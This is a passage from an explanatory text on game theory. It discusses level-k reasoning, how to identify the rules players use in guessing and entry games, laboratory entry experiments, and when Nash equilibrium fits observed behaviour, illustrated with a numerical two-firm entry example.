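- for each number of rounds of removal, some guesses are possible only with that number of rounds or fewer
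- the analyst knows, or can separately identify, how players choose within the range that a rule allows.

The last condition is another version of the selection problem. Without it, a player who completes one round of removal and then always picks the equilibrium guess would look exactly like a Nash player. Kline assumes players choose evenly within the range, which fits the data reasonably well. The condition on the list of rules is also unavoidable, because infinitely many rules match any observed behaviour in the games played but differ in other games.

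Subjects may also appear to switch between rules because the model leaves something out, such as learning during the experiment or differences in how hard they found the games. Withholding the results limits learning but doesn't make the games equally difficult.

### Entry games in the laboratory

Entry games are less suited to this method because each player can only enter or stay out, and removal rules out neither choice in a contested market. Kline's model also assumes a single pure equilibrium, although it could be extended if some observable feature distinguished the equilibria.

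Experiments on entry have mostly compared the number of entrants with the equilibrium number. Daniel Kahneman reported in 1988 that when groups chose simultaneously, without communicating, whether to enter a market with limited capacity, the number who entered was surprisingly close to equilibrium. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) that more people entered when profits depended on skill rather than chance, apparently because people overrated their own ability.

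An equilibrium number of entrants doesn't show that the players reasoned their way to equilibrium. Suppose each of two firms would earn 0.4 by entering alone and 0.5 less if both entered. A one-step firm thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out, so it expects to earn 0.15 and enters. A two-step firm expects a one-step rival to enter, so it stays out. If a one-step firm faces a two-step firm, exactly one enters, as in a pure Nash equilibrium, although the one-step firm did not predict its rival's choice. Two one-step firms would both enter and lose 0.1 each.

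### Matching the assumption to the players

Nash equilibrium seems to approximate behaviour fairly well when people make the same kind of decision many times, see the results quickly and lose money by making mistakes. An airline choosing among thousands of routes is closer to this case than the internet providers choosing a modem type in 1997, whose managers seemed to think only a few steps ahead. For new decisions made without feedback, results from the guessing games support limited reasoning, and quantal response equilibrium may also fit because it allows for mistakes.

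Repetition alone may not bring play to equilibrium. In an experiment Barry O'Neill published in 1987, 25 fixed pairs each played a simple card game 105 times. The test that men's tennis passed rejects equal win rates for these subjects every time, even with only 5,250 decisions. Women's tennis, with more than 150,000 serves, came much closer to equilibrium. Tennis professionals have had years of practice and much larger rewards, and the players who did badly have mostly dropped out. Firms in an established industry may resemble them if unsuccessful firms leave, but the newest entrants may not.

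In the running example, a one-step firm enters when its monopoly profit exceeds half the competition effect, or 0.25, which happens in 40.1% of markets. Like a maxmin firm, it ignores its rival's profits, so an analyst who assumed Nash play or rationalizability and didn't know average monopoly profit would again conclude that competition has no effect, when the true effect is 0.5. Level-1 rationality allows for such firms, but an analyst who assumed it could conclude only that the effect is at least 0.25, even knowing that monopoly profits average zero.
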